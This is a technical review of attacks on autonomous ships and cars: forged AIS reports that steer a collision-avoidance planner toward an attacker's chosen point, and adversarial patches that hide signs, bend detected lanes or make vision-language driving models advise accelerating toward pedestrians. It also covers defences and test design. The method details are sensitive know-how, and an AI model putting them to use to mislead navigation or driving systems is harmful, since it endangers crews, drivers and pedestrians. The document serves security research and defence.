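To judge the risk of collision, a ship's software computes the closest point of approach (CPA), which is where two ships will be nearest to each other if both keep their course and speed. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and $\mathbf{v}$ its relative velocity. The time to the closest point and the distance between the ships at that time are

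$$t_{\text{CPA}} = -\frac{\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2}, \qquad d_{\text{CPA}} = \lVert \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\, t_{\text{CPA}} \rVert$$

Suppose an AIS report places a ship 6 nautical miles ahead and 0.2 nautical miles to the left. Both ships are travelling at 10 knots in opposite directions, so they close at 20 knots. With distances to the right and ahead as the two coordinates, $\mathbf{r} = (-0.2,\ 6)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (0,\ -20)$. This gives

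$$t_{\text{CPA}} = \frac{6 \times 20}{20^2} = 0.3 \text{ hours}, \qquad d_{\text{CPA}} = 0.2 \text{ nautical miles}$$

The ships will pass 370 metres apart in 18 minutes, so software set to keep them at least one nautical mile apart has to act. Its only data on the other ship comes from the AIS report, so an attacker who forges the report controls whether the software detects a danger.

The attacker also knows which way the ship will turn. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea, known as COLREG, distinguish crossing, overtaking and head-on encounters between two powered vessels. In most crossing and overtaking encounters, one vessel gives way and the other holds its course. But when two vessels meet head-on or nearly so, Rule 14 requires both to turn to starboard (right). An autonomous ship that obeys the rules will therefore turn right if a spoofed AIS signal shows a ship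 approaching head-on.

The size of the turn is also fairly predictable. Because the two ships in the example have the same speed, a turn by angle $\theta$ rotates their relative motion by half that angle. If the invented ship holds its course, the new passing distance is

$$d = 0.2\cos\frac{\theta}{2} + 6\sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

A prompt turn of about 15 degrees raises this distance to one nautical mile and takes the real ship 0.8 nautical miles to the right of its planned track. If the attacker places the invented ship 0.2 nautical miles to the right instead of to the left, the calculated turn is 23 degrees and the displacement is 1.2 nautical miles. Moving the invented ship 0.4 nautical miles sideways therefore moves the real one about as far.

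A single false AIS message may not be enough to make a ship manoeuvre. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) turns the COLREG encounters into formal specifications that require a manoeuvre only after an encounter has persisted for a set time. This would filter out a stray report, but an attacker can keep sending false messages until that time has passed.

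### The Genoa experiments

In 2022, Longo, Martelli and colleagues at the University of Genoa tested how precisely an attacker could exploit these behaviours. Their paper, *Collision-avoidance capabilities reduction after a cyber-attack to the navigation sensors*, describes an attack on a planner that two of them had helped to develop. Every 30 seconds, the planner predicts where nearby ships will go and computes a new route around them. It first looks for a route that obeys COLREG, stays about one nautical mile from other ships and adds little distance. If there is none, it drops the COLREG requirement, and as a last resort it reduces the safety distance. It avoids collisions by steering and does not slow down.

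The researchers assumed that the attacker was already connected to the ship's navigation network. From there, the attacker can read the ship's position, speed and planned waypoints, and insert false AIS reports. The attacker does not have the planner's code, so they have to learn how the planner behaves by watching it.

That learning took 1,100 simulated voyages, each along a straight leg of 15 nautical miles. In 100 of them, with no other traffic, the ship stayed close to its planned line. The researchers counted any deviation over 59.8 metres, three standard deviations above the average, as an evasive manoeuvre. In the other 1,000 voyages, a ship approached head-on from between 2 and 13 nautical miles ahead, up to 500 metres to one side. The planner most often kept 2,130 metres away from it, almost regardless of speed, and never went more than about 3,000 metres off the line.

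The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on about 1.5 million data points from these encounters. The attacker gives the model the point where they want the real ship to go, and it returns a position for the invented ship. The invented ship also turns 30 degrees to starboard as the two approach, so that it looks plausible.

The team ran 96,780 simulated attacks, with targets spread across the whole area that the ship's evasive manoeuvres could reach. The ship's closest approach to the target averaged 470 metres, with a standard deviation of 371 metres. It often came within 100 metres of targets near the path of an ordinary evasive turn, but it missed some others by more than 1.5 kilometres. The researchers think targets near the original line were difficult partly because the model had been trained only on head-on encounters. Points far to the side were out of reach because the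 planner tends to choose short detours.

A miss of 470 metres matters little to an attacker who wants to push a ship across a maritime border or delay its cargo, two of the aims the researchers consider, but it matters much more to one who wants the ship to hit a particular rock. The study also lacks a comparison with invented ships placed at random. Any head-on ship makes the planner turn right, so some targets would have been near the resulting path anyway, and the average miss alone does not show how much the model contributed.

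*Adversarial waypoint injection attacks on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) collision avoidance* (Longo, Martelli and colleagues, 2023) extended the first study with crossing and overtaking encounters. The mean distance from the attacker's chosen point fell to 133 metres, less than the length of many cargo ships. The added encounters probably explain part of the improvement, since the first study had suggested choosing a different model for each kind of target.

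Both results are system-level because the simulated ship followed the false route and its movement affected what the planner did next. But the navigation system in the 2022 study took its information about other ships from AIS alone, with no radar or camera to contradict a false report. Longo and colleagues chose this setup to question what they call "blind trust" in sensor data. The experiments therefore show what can happen to a ship that relies entirely on AIS, but not how common such ships are.

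### Forging reports on board and by radio

Access to the ship's navigation network is a much stronger assumption than the ability to broadcast a false AIS report. An attacker on the network has already got past its defences, and can see the planned route and watch the ship react. An attacker with only a radio transmitter must be within range, cannot read the waypoints, and sends the false report to every receiver in the area, including coastguards' and other ships'.

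The planner could react the same way in both cases, because a well-formed false report received by radio should reach it just as one inserted on board does. The finding that an invented ship can make this planner turn therefore probably applies to radio attacks too. The distances of 470 and 133 metres are less likely to apply, because the attacker achieved them with information from inside the ship.

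Longo and colleagues argue that attackers could learn how a planner behaves from public data on ship movements. That is plausible for a common planner, since AIS records show how ships respond to one another. It would be harder for a rare planner, which would appear in fewer encounters, because the attacker in the 2022 study had 1,000 head-on encounters to learn from. Public records also lack the planned waypoints, so the attacker would have to guess when a ship had left its route.

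Comparing AIS with radar works well against a false radio report, but an attacker who can write to the ship's navigation network may also be able to forge the radar data on it.

### Comparing AIS with radar and cameras

Longo and colleagues recommend combining AIS with radar, lidar and cameras. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, built and tested such a system at the University of Plymouth. It uses three image-recognition models to find ships on the AIS display, the radar display and the camera image, then compares the results in three checks. The first looks for a matching contact from another sensor, and the second tests whether the positions agree. The third compares the ship's size as reported by AIS with the size of its radar echo, and is meant to catch an attacker who uses a well-placed buoy to supply the echo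 for an invented oil tanker.

Each check raises or lowers the system's confidence in a contact. If $C_0$ is the original confidence, $\delta_k$ the weight of check $k$, and $s_k$ is $+1$ for a pass and $-1$ for a failure, the final score is

$$C = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ C_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \delta_k s_k\right)\right)$$

For example, if each check has a weight of 0.3, an AIS contact that starts with a score of 0.7 and fails all three checks ends at zero. The system shows the score to a remote operator and keeps the contact on the display.

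The researchers added false AIS and radar contacts to recordings from *Bauza*, an uncrewed vessel that the university operates. They ran 100 examples for each number of false contacts. The table gives the mean squared error of the confidence score, where zero means the system assigned no confidence to the false contacts.

| False contacts in the scene | Recognition models alone | With the three checks |
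|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The checks worked perfectly against a single false contact but did little against three, where the average confidence in the false contacts fell only from 0.80 to 0.69, still high enough to worry an operator. The defence improved only between three and five false contacts, although Walter and colleagues write that it improves as false contacts are added. One possible explanation for the weakness is that a false AIS contact and a false radar contact sometimes lay close enough together to confirm each other. If so, the weakness would matter less against an attacker who can forge only AIS.

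These are component-level results. The test measured a score, and no planner used that score to steer.

### What a signature can prove

Cryptographic signatures would let a receiver check an AIS message without a second sensor. According to *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication*, authentication ensures that a message comes from a genuine source and has not been altered since transmission. It does not ensure that the position in the message is correct. A signed message will still give a false position if the crew falsifies it or if the ship's satellite receiver is spoofed.

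| What is false | Comparison with radar | Signed messages |
|---|---|---|
| A crew's report of its own position | No echo at the reported position, and an unexplained one where the ship really is | No help, because the sender is genuine |
| The position of a ship with a spoofed satellite receiver | The same, although the observing ship's own position may also be wrong | No help, because the sender is genuine |
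| An invented ship, sent by radio | No echo | The signature is missing or invalid |
| An invented ship, inserted on the ship's own network | No echo, unless the attacker forges the radar data too | Helps only if the planner receives the signature and checks it |

Signatures would thus help most against invented ships. The lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland have already broadcast signed messages, and their system leaves existing AIS messages unchanged so that older equipment can still read them. In December 2022, IALA, the international body for lighthouses, buoys and similar aids, recommended that its members work towards a way to authenticate all the data in their field.

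In May 2026 IMO's safety committee brought the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), which could carry the signatures, into its rules and adopted performance standards for the equipment on ships. *Brief* (2026), a summary by the ship classification society ABS, describes VDES as an alternative to AIS. But *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* points out that an attacker can forge VDES messages as easily as AIS messages unless authentication is added.

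Even if signed AIS reports were introduced, ships would replace their transmitters gradually, so for years most unsigned reports would come from legitimate ships with older equipment. A planner that rejected these reports would miss real ships. It could treat a missing signature as a reason to doubt a report, but not as proof that the report was false.

### Whether to give way to an unconfirmed ship

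A planner that ignores every ship seen only on AIS would defeat the simplest attacks, but it would also ignore some real ships. A headland can hide a vessel from radar and cameras while its AIS signal still gets through, and waves can mask a small boat's radar echo. Kufoalor, Wilthil and colleagues (2019) note in *Autonomous COLREGs-Compliant Decision Making using Maritime Radar Tracking and Model Predictive Control* that a planner relying on radar has to cope with false tracks and with real ships whose tracks it loses.

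The Plymouth results may show this drawback. On 300 scenes without an attack, the three checks reduced the mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.12, so they usually raised confidence in real ships. But the errors varied more, with a range of 0.77 compared with 0.62 for the recognition models alone. The checks may have lowered confidence in some real contacts because no other sensor confirmed them. The scoring formula cannot distinguish a real boat that radar has missed from an invented one if both fail the same checks.

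The decision depends on what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an unconfirmed ship is real, $L$ the loss if the planner ignores it and it is real, and $D$ the cost of the detour. Giving way is the better choice when

$$pL > D$$

Suppose a collision would cost $10 million and a detour $1,000. The planner should then give way if there is more than one chance in 10,000 that the ship is real. In open water, it should therefore usually turn even when the ship is very likely fake, and an attacker can do little more than make it waste some fuel.

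The calculation changes when the detour is dangerous. If there is a shoal to starboard, $D$ may be as large as $L$, and an attacker would choose such a place. A sensible planner would keep the unconfirmed ship on its list but would not steer into shallow water or across a border to avoid it. It could also slow down, which the Genoa planner could not do. In the head-on example, slowing from 10 to 5 knots extends the time to the closest approach from 18 to 24 minutes, which gives the radar, the cameras or a remote operator six more minutes to find out whether anything is there.

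### Tests that do not take AIS for granted

Tests of collision avoidance commonly treat AIS tracks as the true positions of other ships. This is reasonable for checking whether a planner obeys COLREG, but such a test can't show how the planner handles a false report. Sea trials with real sensors can have the same limitation. *Autonomous Marine Collision Avoidance With Sensor Fusion of AIS and Radar* (Hem, Brekke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which a 6-metre autonomous vessel that combined radar with AIS avoided two other vessels as intended. The trial shows that the combination works in ordinary encounters, but not whether it resists forged AIS reports.

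Some recent tests do feed a planner imperfect data. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, added random errors to the positions of other ships in a closed-loop simulator and ran 1,000 simulations at each error level. In a crossing encounter, the average closest approach fell from 358 metres without errors to about 330 metres once the errors had a standard deviation of 8 metres or more. The errors had less effect in head-on encounters. The ship also changed course more often as the errors grew, although COLREG calls for few, obvious course changes.

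These random errors are more like those of a poor sensor than those an attacker would introduce. They change with each measurement, so the simulator's tracking software can smooth them out. Forged reports can be wrong by several kilometres, consistently in the same direction, and smoothing would not remove that error. Løvoll and colleagues leave malicious interference to future work. Their simulator could accommodate it fairly easily, since its modules are replaceable and one already alters the data the planner receives.

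Other work reduces the dependence on AIS without testing an attack. Zaccone, Ponzini and Martelli (2026), in *Experimental validation of a modular navigation architecture for marine autonomous surface vehicles*, detected obstacles with lidar. Two of them had also worked on the Genoa attacks. Engineers have also tested collision avoidance by showing simulated traffic to a real vessel, as in *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels Integrating Simulation and Physical Vessels* (2025). The same method could simulate an attack by adding a fake ship, without transmitting false radio signals.

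The Plymouth study comes closest to a test that does not rely on AIS being correct, but it tested a cross-check without a planner. The Genoa team's planner had no cross-check, so neither study tested the two together. A test of the complete system would run it at least twice in the same stretch of water, with a shoal to starboard. In one run, AIS would report a nonexistent ship approaching head-on. In the other, the ship would be real, but the tester would suppress its radar echo and camera image. To pass, the system would have to stay out of the shallows in the first run and keep a safe distance from the other ship in the second. The system would receive the same data at the start of both runs, so neither a planner that always turns nor one that ignores unconfirmed ships could pass both.

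## How adversarial patches are made and how they score in laboratory and simulator tests

Forging satellite signals or AIS reports requires a radio transmitter or access to the vehicle's network, while making an adversarial patch requires only a printer and some computing beforehand. But the pattern can't change once it is in place, so it has to work on passing cars at different distances and angles and in different light. Much of the research on patches is about making them robust to these variations.

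Patch attacks have several goals. In a hiding attack, the software misses a real object, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian. In an appearing attack, the software reports a sign that isn't there, for example by detecting one in an advertising poster. A patch on the road surface bends the lane lines that the software detects, so the car steers out of its lane. Some attacks on signs make the software mislabel them, for example by taking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. This has much the same effect on the car as hiding the stop sign.

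### Computing a pattern that survives the road

To compute a patch, the attacker measures how far the model's output is from the wrong output they want, and adjusts the pattern to reduce that distance. A pattern computed for a single photograph often fails once the camera moves. The usual remedy is to average over many viewing conditions, a method called expectation over transformations (EOT). Its objective can take this form:

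$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,T}\Big[\,J\big(f(x \oplus T(\delta)),\ y^{*}\big)\Big] + \lambda R(\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $x$ is an image of the scene, and $T$ is a random change in how the pattern looks, such as a rotation, a smaller size or dimmer light. The symbol $\oplus$ means pasting the changed pattern into the image. The model is $f$, the output the attacker wants is $y^{*}$, and the loss $J$ is large when the model's output is far from $y^{*}$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over scenes and changes. The term $R(\delta)$ penalises patterns that are hard to print or too conspicuous, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. An attacker who would accept any mistake can instead maximise the model's average error relative to the correct output.

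The calculation starts from a rough pattern, often random noise. In each round, a program pastes the current pattern into images of the scene, with a different random rotation, size and brightness each time. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses four such variations per image, with rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and brightness changes of up to 20%. The program runs the model on every version and averages the losses. It then works out whether making each pixel of the pattern slightly lighter or darker would lower that average, adjusts all the pixels a little accordingly, and begins the next round. This can take thousands of rounds.

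Minimising the average loss favours patterns that work reasonably well in all conditions. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one pattern has losses of 0.1, 2.0 and 2.4 at short, medium and long range, and another has 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The first is the better attack at short range, but its average loss is 1.5 compared with 0.8 for the second, so the optimisation moves towards the second.

In a white-box attack, the program calculates the pixel changes from the model's parameters. A black-box attacker can estimate them by trial and error if they can run test images through the model. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tried 40 slightly altered versions of the patch in each round, or about 6,000 over 150 rounds. An attacker who can't query the target has to make the patch using another model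 and rely on it also working on the target, which is called transfer.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known early attack on road signs is Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They averaged the pattern's effect over photographs of real signs as well as artificially altered images, because artificial changes can miss physical effects. Their penalty included a printability score, which grows as the pattern's colours move away from those a printer can reproduce. They also confined the pattern to the sign. To decide where to put stickers, they first ran the optimisation over the whole sign with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, which showed where the model was most vulnerable.

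The team trained two sign classifiers and ran white-box attacks on both. In stationary tests, they photographed the altered stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. They also filmed it with a phone from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, and checked every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the classifier read the stop sign as a particular speed limit.

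| Attack | Stationary photographs | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign, first classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers, first classifier | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti, first classifier | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers, second classifier | 80% | 87.5% |

Both models were classifiers, which assign a label to a picture of a single sign. The researchers had cropped each picture by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the share of pictures given the intended wrong label fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a car more commonly uses a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole camera image as well as label it. That review and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) both cite tests in which RP2's altered signs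 did not fool the detectors of the time.

That limitation makes the 2017 percentages a poor guide to what would happen in a car. However, Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of the same method, RP2, computed against a detector, fooled one without any cropping.

### A road patch that bends the lane

Because of the steering limit described in the first section, a single misread frame moves a car at 45 miles per hour sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, so an attack on lane detection has to work over many frames. Once the car begins to turn, the attack also changes later camera images, because the camera records the patch from a new position.

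In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by adding a model of the car's motion to the optimisation. For each steering command, their program calculates the car's next position and generates the camera image from there. It then adjusts the pattern to bend the detected lane in all of these images. The resulting pattern looks like a dirty road repair. It uses only shades of grey, is darker than the real lane lines and leaves them unchanged.

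The team tested the attack on the lane-centring software in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, using 80 scenarios from recorded drives. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average driver's reaction time. This meant moving sideways by 0.735 metres on motorways and 0.285 metres on local roads. With patches 24 to 36 metres long, the attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of scenarios and took 0.9 seconds on average.

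They also compared it with two simpler attacks. One averaged over random shifts and viewing angles of a single camera frame, as ordinary EOT does. The other painted false lane lines.

| Length of the altered area | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty road patch | 66.25% | 82.5% | 90.75% | 100% |
| Averaging over a single frame | 0% | 8.75% | 21.25% | 50% |
| False lane lines | 2.5% | 13.75% | 31.25% | 53.75% |

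Averaging over views is therefore not enough when the car's reaction determines what the camera records next. The attacker has to predict that reaction, which requires detailed knowledge of the car. Patches designed for one version of OpenPilot's lane detector had an average transfer rate of 63% when applied to other versions.

Sato and colleagues had no private track on which to lay a full-size patch, so they tested the physical steps separately. They printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at them. The software computed a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the intended 23.4 degrees, and the effect held under 12 lighting levels. The printed patch represented one 12 metres long, and patches of that length had succeeded in only two thirds of the recorded scenarios. In a closed-loop simulator with a 70-metre patch, the car hit a barrier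 or an oncoming truck in every run.

Finally, the researchers drove a Toyota Camry at 45 km/h and fed it the false lane output from the simulator. It hit cardboard obstacles in all ten runs. The lane-departure warning never sounded because it used the same lane detector, and automatic emergency braking never engaged. The Camry's camera did not record a patch, so the trial shows how the car responds to false lane output but not that a printed patch would produce that output at speed.

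### What the usual scores leave out

The Dirty Road scores measure how far the car would move. Most patch studies instead report the share of camera frames in which the model made the intended mistake. This component-level score does not reflect when the mistakes happen.

For example, suppose a car at 50 km/h needs about 24 metres to brake smoothly, and a working detector would recognise a stop sign from 60 metres. If a patch hides the sign until the car is 20 metres away, the car can't stop smoothly. If the patch hides the sign only over the last 40 metres, the software has already had 20 metres to detect it and can be braking. At constant speed, each patch fools the detector in two thirds of the frames.

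A large number of frames can also make a result look more certain than it is. Successive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so several hundred of them may amount to one trial. Fernandez and colleagues used a significance test that accounts for this similarity.

Studies of detectors often report the drop in mean average precision instead. To calculate average precision for one kind of object, such as cars, an evaluator ranks the detections by confidence. Including less confident detections captures more of the real cars but also adds more false detections. Average precision is the share of detections that are correct, averaged as the share of real cars found rises from 0 to 100%. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores across all kinds of object, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

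This score covers both missed and false objects but doesn't account for how dangerous each error is. Missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead counts no more than missing one far away on the pavement. A patch also hides part of the object it is stuck to, which lowers the score whatever the pattern, so a fair test needs a plain patch of the same size as a control.

### The patches of 2025 and 2026

Early patches were conspicuous, and many worked only on the model they were designed for. Ji and colleagues focused on making patches less noticeable. Their patch is a thin ring along the edge of the sign that covers less than 10% of the image on average and leaves the numbers and symbols untouched. A neural network generates the ring and is penalised for colours and textures that differ from the sign's.

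Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, aimed to make a patch that transfers between detectors. They optimised it against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN at once. During training, they adjusted the weight of each detector so that neither dominated, and blanked out random parts of the patch to spread its effect over the whole surface. The patch goes on an object, such as the back of a truck, and mainly hides that object from detectors.

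Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tackled both problems in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, adjusts the inputs of an image generator, rather than the pixels directly, until a recognition system identifies the resulting picture, such as an octagon with a ghost painted on it, as a stop sign. The objective also steers the picture away from the word "STOP", which people would recognise. Only 21% of survey participants thought that the pictures contained a real stop sign, but no more than 41% thought such an image likely to appear in daily life.

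The table gives the average precision of Zhu and colleagues' detectors with a plain grey patch and then with the adversarial one. The other figures are success rates.

| | White-box result | Black-box result | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge ring (Ji and colleagues) | 80–92% of images, across four classifiers | Up to 74% of images | A4 prints at 0.5 to 1.5 metres: 78% white-box, 43–52% black-box |
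| Patch on objects (Zhu and colleagues) | From 58.9% to 23.6% (YOLOv5); from 47.0% to 29.3% (Faster R-CNN) | From 56.9% to 32.1% (SSD) | Indoor and outdoor examples, without success rates |
| Generated poster (Ma and colleagues) | 92% of frames for a stop sign, 98% for a 5 km/h limit | 64–100% for a stop sign on six detectors; 84% for the limit on one | All of these figures come from outdoor video |

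The black-box figures for the edge ring are inflated. Ji and colleagues selected patterns that had already fooled the model they were designed on, so the 74% excludes the patterns that failed on that model. Their printed test also began with the patterns that transferred best. That test placed a camera within 1.5 metres of a sheet of paper, which gives little evidence about a car approaching a full-size sign, and even within that range the success rate fell with distance.

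Training on the target detector helped Zhu and colleagues' patch less than one might expect. The SSD detector's average precision was 32.1% when they had not used it in training, and between 21.0% and 30.7% when they had. For YOLOv5, the figure without it in training was 28.2%, within the range of 22.9% to 33.1% measured with it. An attacker who does not know which detector a car uses may therefore lose little, although these results come from patches pasted digitally onto photographs.

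DiffSign has the strongest physical evidence. Ma and colleagues printed posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres, at several angles, with a camera configured like those in Baidu's Apollo. The false speed limit was detected in at least 96% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The rate for the false stop sign fell from 85% in sunshine to 75% under cloud and 48% at night. Distance also affected some detectors. YOLOv4 detected the stop sign in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% beyond 25 metres.

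DiffSign transfers between detectors much better than SIB, an earlier method. In 1,000 digital test images, SIB fooled the detector used to compute it 98.6% of the time, but the seven others only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time. DiffSign averaged 82.7% across all eight. Digital results did not always predict outdoor results, however. The detector DETR reported the false stop sign in 42% of the digital images and 99% of the outdoor frames.

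Ma and colleagues also ran a closed-loop simulation of a car approaching a false stop sign. DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs, while the earlier attacks never did. They attribute the difference to range, because the simulated car recognised SIB's pattern only when it was close, too late to affect its driving. They also tested their posters on two production cars, as the next section describes.

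### Driving models that reason in words

Some experimental systems replace the separate detector and planner with a vision-language model, which uses camera images to describe the scene in words and recommend an action. Such a model might resist patches better if it could reason that a pedestrian near a crossing matters more than an odd advertisement, but the published tests give little support for this.

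Fernandez and colleagues attacked three of these models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scene, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and the patch fills a one-square-metre advertising panel on a bus shelter. In the other, a car drives at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier and passes a two-square-metre billboard. An attack counts as successful in a frame if the model recommends accelerating towards the pedestrian or turning into the barrier.

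| Model | Unsafe advice, no attack (both scenes) | Unsafe advice, with patch (both scenes) | Pedestrian mentioned, no attack | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

LeapVAD, which has a component that picks out critical objects, mentioned the pedestrian more often under attack than the other models did. At the crossing, it did so in 48.2% of frames but recommended accelerating in 68.4%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so in at least 16.6% of frames it mentioned a pedestrian and still recommended accelerating, an error that a better detector alone would not have prevented. The researchers counted mentions by searching for words such as "pedestrian", so a sentence denying that there was one would also count.

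The longest unbroken run of bad advice averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, sampled every half second, so a filter that waits for three to five frames to agree would not have removed it. The run lengths are hard to convert into seconds. At the stated speeds, the car would pass the patch about 3.5 seconds after it came into view, which allows seven or eight frames, but the researchers report 8 to 12 per trial. They scored the models' recommendations and did not report how often the simulated car hit anything.

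An attacker does not need to know which of the three models a car uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) designed a patch for each model and tested it on the other two. The patches fooled the model they were designed for in 78.5% to 89.1% of frames, and the other models in 64.7% to 79.4%. Patches transferred better between Dolphins and LeapVAD than between other pairs, which the researchers attribute to similar image-processing components. If so, using several driving models in a fleet would add little protection when those models have similar components.

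*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes another attack, a physical camouflage pattern that led several models to give wrong driving commands from different viewpoints. Vision-language models can also process text in images, so an attacker could try printed words. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 typographic attack on driving models, but Fernandez and colleagues tested only computed patterns.

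The newer designs have not fared better than conventional detectors so far. It is harder to judge whether they fare worse, because none of these studies ran the same attack on both. One disadvantage of the newer designs is that a patch can change the recommended action directly. The bus-shelter patch did this even though it covered only 5–7% of the image's width near the crossing and did not touch the pedestrian. In a conventional system, an error in the object list still has to get past tracking and planning, and another sensor can contradict it.

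### Defences and what they cost

A defence must stop attacks without worsening ordinary driving, and must process images as fast as the camera captures them. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues grade defences on speed, adaptability to new attacks, use of computing resources and ease of interpretation. Few published success rates cover more than one of these.

The simplest defences alter the camera image before the model processes it, such as by blurring it or compressing it as a JPEG file. Sato and colleagues tried five such filters against the dirty road patch. At settings that did not impair normal driving, the attack still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios. Stronger settings stopped more attacks but also made the car leave its lane when there was no patch. The filters remove faint, fine-grained changes, but a pattern designed to survive printing has stronger, coarser ones.

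Other defences look for the patch and mask it. Ma and colleagues tested three of them on DiffSign. NAPGuard left the attack's success rate at 83%, about what it was with no defence, while the detector still found 97% of genuine signs. SAC reduced the success rate to 58%. NutNet reduced it to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. A patch that resembles ordinary street art is hard to mask without also masking genuine signs.

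DiffSign's pictures were not computed to evade any of these defences. An adaptive attack targets a defence by including it in the optimisation. If $D$ is the step that cleans or masks the image, the attacker replaces $f(\cdot)$ in the objective with $f(D(\cdot))$ and searches for a pattern that works on the combination. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images. It found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. Defences that used complex or random processing, or relied on properties common to all patches, held up relatively well. It also found that accuracy at locating patches was a poor measure of protection, and that average precision for the attacked object was a better one.

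In adversarial training, engineers add attacked images to the training data so that the model learns to answer correctly despite the attack. This adds no extra step while the car is driving, but training takes more computing. Each training step takes roughly eleven times as much if the engineers compute a new ten-round attack for every image. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and a model trained on one type of patch may not resist another. There is little evidence on how well it works for driving. Sato and colleagues left adversarial training of lane detectors to future work, and Ma and colleagues tested only defences that don't require retraining the sign detector.

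A vehicle can check its camera against another source without recognising the patch. Lidar or radar can detect a truck whose printed pattern hides it from the camera model. For lanes, Sato and colleagues suggest a detailed map or lidar, which can detect painted lines by their different reflectivity, but they did not measure how well either works. In 2020 they put the price of a lidar at $4,000 or more and noted that driver-assistance systems generally used neither lidar nor such maps. The LD3 defence described earlier compares the lane lines with a map, and it withstood an attack on the lane detector.

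The second source has to be independent, which the Camry's lane-departure warning was not. It also has to contain the information being checked. Lidar can confirm that a flat board stands beside the road, but not whether it is a poster or a real sign. A map of speed limits could contradict a false 5 km/h sign on a motorway, but it would also contradict a genuine temporary limit at roadworks.

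## Adversarial patches tested on production cars and working vessels

The patch scores in the previous section come mostly from photographs, research detectors and simulators. The sign-recognition system in a production car is harder to study because its maker does not publish the model or how the software uses the model's output. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four production cars. Most of the patches had no effect, but two hid a stop sign from one of the cars on every attempt.

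### Three attacks on four cars

The researchers, from the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University, borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models, all from the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and name five models, one of which they did not test. Each car has a windscreen camera that reads signs and a display that shows them to the driver. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

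The researchers chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: SIB (2019), FTE (2022) and a 2018 version of RP2, the sticker attack described earlier. None of the original teams had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt all three. Against the original targets, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE scored within three percentage points of the published rates, and the rebuilt SIB scored 24 points higher than its published rate.

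The team computed each attack against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Five pairings of car and sign, three attacks and two detectors made 30 combinations, and they ran each one three times.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at the site's limit of 5 mph. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to recognise even an unaltered one. The attack succeeded if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. This was a system-level test of the driver's display and did not test whether any car would brake.

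| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

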